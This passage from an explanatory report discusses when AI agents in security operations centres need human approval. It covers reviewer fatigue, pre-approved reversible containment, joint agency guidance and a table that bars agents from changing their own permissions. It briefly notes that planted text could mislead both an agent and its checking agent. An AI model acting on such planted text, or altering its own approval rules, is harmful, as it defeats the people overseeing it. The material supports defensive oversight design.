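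When the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run organisation, was breached, Columbus reports that it detected the attack in 19 minutes but took 19 hours to mount its first response and another nine to contain it. Its volunteers had to assemble in person. Approval takes a minute or two if an analyst is on duty and has the evidence, but it can take all night if the request waits for the office to open. A company that requires approval therefore needs someone available whenever its agent is running.

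Alert volume is a problem even for a full team. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, writes that companies face more than 3,000 alerts a day and that two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep up. Bono's analysts appear to have spent about two minutes on each email. At that pace, 3,000 alerts would take 100 hours of work a day.

Asking for approval more often can also make each answer less reliable. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending every action to a tired reviewer can be less safe than sending fewer. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with this, because 50 routine prompts can make a dangerous one that follows harder to catch.

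These arguments are weaker if a person has to approve only actions, not every alert. In Canale's simulation, automatic containment took only 16 actions a day, which one person could check carefully. Relying on the model's confidence instead doesn't remove the need for this check. When Canale raised the confidence required for automatic containment from 0.8 to 0.95, wrongful actions fell only from 2 a day to 1.3.

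### Actions to approve in advance

An agent may need to contain an intruder too quickly to wait for approval, but changes that weaken the company's defences, such as excluding a folder from malware scanning, don't need to happen within 27 seconds. A company can therefore approve a few narrow, reversible and short-lived actions in advance, and require a person to review changes to policy and anything that reduces protection.

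Official guidance supports matching oversight to the possible harm. In May 2026, Australia's cyber security centre and five agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies want to keep human approval for high-impact actions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim advice in August, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* summarises as a call for human oversight, sandboxing and tightly controlled access. DIGIT adds that the right level of human involvement depends on what could happen if the agent acted unexpectedly.

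Rittenhouse and Johnson's guidance, as reported by Help Net Security, lets low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high. It also lets software suspend an agent without waiting for a person if the agent crosses a set threshold. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for SOC agents, allows reversible containment after a second agent has checked the evidence, but always requires a person for irreversible, high-stakes changes to the network. However, the same planted text could also mislead the second agent.

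For a SOC, the division might look like this:

| Action | Who approves it, and when |
|---|---|
| Block one outside address from the server's own record for a few minutes | The company, in advance |
| Isolate one ordinary laptop briefly, based on the EDR software's own record | The company, in advance; a person decides whether to extend it |
| Isolate a server or disable an account | A person, before it happens |
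| Change DNS or firewall policy | A person, who sees the old and new settings |
| Allow an address, exclude a file from scanning or switch off an alert rule | A person, after checking evidence the agent didn't write |
| Change the agent's own permissions or its approval rules | Nobody, if the request comes from the agent |

A reversible action can still do serious harm. Isolating a hospital's patient records for ten minutes may be technically easy to undo, but the delay could harm a patient. Before an attack starts, the company has to decide which computers are ordinary enough to isolate briefly. Isolating one of them then cuts off any intruder while the analyst looks at the evidence.

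Deciding whether to require approval is hardest when an action is both urgent and disruptive. If an intruder is using an employee's real password, waiting for approval to disable the account gives the intruder more time, but disabling it automatically lets anyone who can mislead the agent lock out staff. A company could accept that risk for ordinary accounts and still require approval for administrators' accounts. Releasing a wrongly isolated computer can also be urgent, but it reduces protection, so a person should make that decision.

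Rules written in advance help only if they allow or forbid an action outright. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision until the prompt appears, when the reviewer may be busy or tired. In another part of Yan's experiment, 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action before the simulated day began. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant later asked about actions beyond its task, they approved 67%, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. The groups' procedures differed in several ways, so it isn't clear why the rule-writers approved more.

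A SOC can use "never" more often than Yan's participants did. For example, if a triage agent suggests excluding a program from malware scanning, the gate can block the change outright and leave a note for the analyst. An analyst who thinks the exclusion is justified can investigate the program and add the exclusion by hand.
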